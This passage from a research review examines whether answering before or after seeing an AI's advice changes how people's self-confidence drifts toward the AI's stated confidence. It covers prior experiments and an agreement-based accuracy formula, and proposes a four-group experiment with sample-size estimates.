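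Kokje and colleagues measured confidence only in the answer-first block and only after disagreements. Compared with when they made a mistake, people were surer when they rightly rejected the AI's answer but no surer when they rightly accepted it. Kokje and colleagues interpret this as scepticism toward advice that contradicts a judgement people have already made. The pattern could also arise without scepticism, because people who rightly reject advice have often been sure from the start, while those who accept it have just learned that they may have been wrong.

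All these ratings measure final confidence. They don't show whether either order changes how sure people are of answers they give without help.

### Whether order changes carry-over

No published experiment seems to have varied both the AI's confidence level and whether people answer before or after seeing its advice, and then measured their self-confidence on later items. A limited search could have missed one, though.

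Yan's experiment comes closest to testing this. About two weeks after the main session, participants judged six new scenarios without an AI. The answer-first group got 47% right and the advice-first group 41%, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.12). Participants also rated their confidence during this later test, but Yan's main results for it cover only accuracy. A difference in confidence would not have shown convergence anyway, because the recommendations did not vary in stated confidence.

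Answering before seeing the AI's advice could plausibly reduce carry-over. Someone who tries each item alone keeps noticing which ones she finds hard, and this could keep her self-confidence close to her actual skill. If she sees the AI's answer from the start, she may never experience the difficulty. She may then remember being sure of most of her answers and forget how much of that certainty came from the AI.

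But answer-first could also raise self-confidence, by letting people see how often the AI agrees with them. Suppose a woman gets no feedback and assumes that the AI is right as often as it claims. If she also assumes that their errors are independent, she can estimate her own accuracy on yes-or-no questions from the share of items on which they agree:

*h* = (agreement − (1 − *a*)) / (2*a* − 1)

Here *h* is her own accuracy and *a* is the AI's. In the income study, people agreed with the AI on about 69% of profiles, so the formula gives the 82% mentioned earlier. This is far above their real accuracy because they shared many of the AI's mistakes. Few people would do this calculation, but many might conclude more crudely that they must be good at the task if a competent AI usually agrees with them.

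If someone saw the AI's advice before answering, agreeing with it would be weaker evidence of their own skill, because their answers would already depend on the AI's. If agreement caused much of the shift in the income study, answering first may have contributed to the shift it was supposed to prevent.

Varying the AI's confidence would help distinguish this explanation from convergence. If the AI had given the same answers with an average confidence of 95%, the same rate of agreement would imply that participants were right only 71% of the time. People who reasoned from agreement would therefore be less confident after working with the more confident AI, while people who converged toward its confidence would be more confident.

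#### Seeing the AI's confidence less often

If people pick up the AI's level of confidence through repeated exposure, showing it less often may protect them better than having them answer first. In the face-matching experiment, the AI's answer appeared on only 15% of the answer-first pairs, or about six out of 40, so a confidence level shown with it would have been just as rare.

Under the simple learning rule used earlier to illustrate carry-over, 40 items with a partner who always states 90% raised a person's expected confidence from 70% to nearly 80%. If she saw the partner's confidence on only 15% of the items, her expected confidence would rise to about 72%. These rough figures depend on invented learning rates, and a person who sees no objection still learns that the AI agrees with her. Hiding the AI's confidence whenever it agrees would also make it harder for her to judge how far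 to trust a shared answer.

#### A test of order and AI confidence together

To measure the effect of order, researchers could randomly assign people to answer either before or after seeing an AI's advice. They would also randomly assign them to one of two versions of the AI, which give the same answers but with an average confidence of either 65% or 90%. Everyone would then judge new items alone and state their confidence. Suppose the people who had answered first average 73% confidence after the confident AI and 69% after the unsure one, while those who had seen the advice first average 78% and 70%. The difference between the two versions would be 4 points for those who answered first and 8 points for those who saw the advice first, so answering first would have halved the AI's effect on people's later confidence.

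Comparing only the two groups that worked with the confident AI would give a difference of 5 points, but this could include a general effect of the order on self-confidence. Researchers need all four groups to separate that from the order's effect on convergence, which makes the experiment expensive. If people's averages have a standard deviation of 7 points, researchers would need about 1,500 participants, compared with 270 in the income study, for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference between the orders. About 800 would be enough if they also measured self-confidence beforehand and those ratings had a correlation of 0.7 with the later ones.

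The advice-first groups would give no unaided ratings while they worked with the AI. Researchers could collect such ratings by giving every group occasional items without advice, which would show how quickly self-confidence shifts when people answer before seeing the advice and when they answer after.
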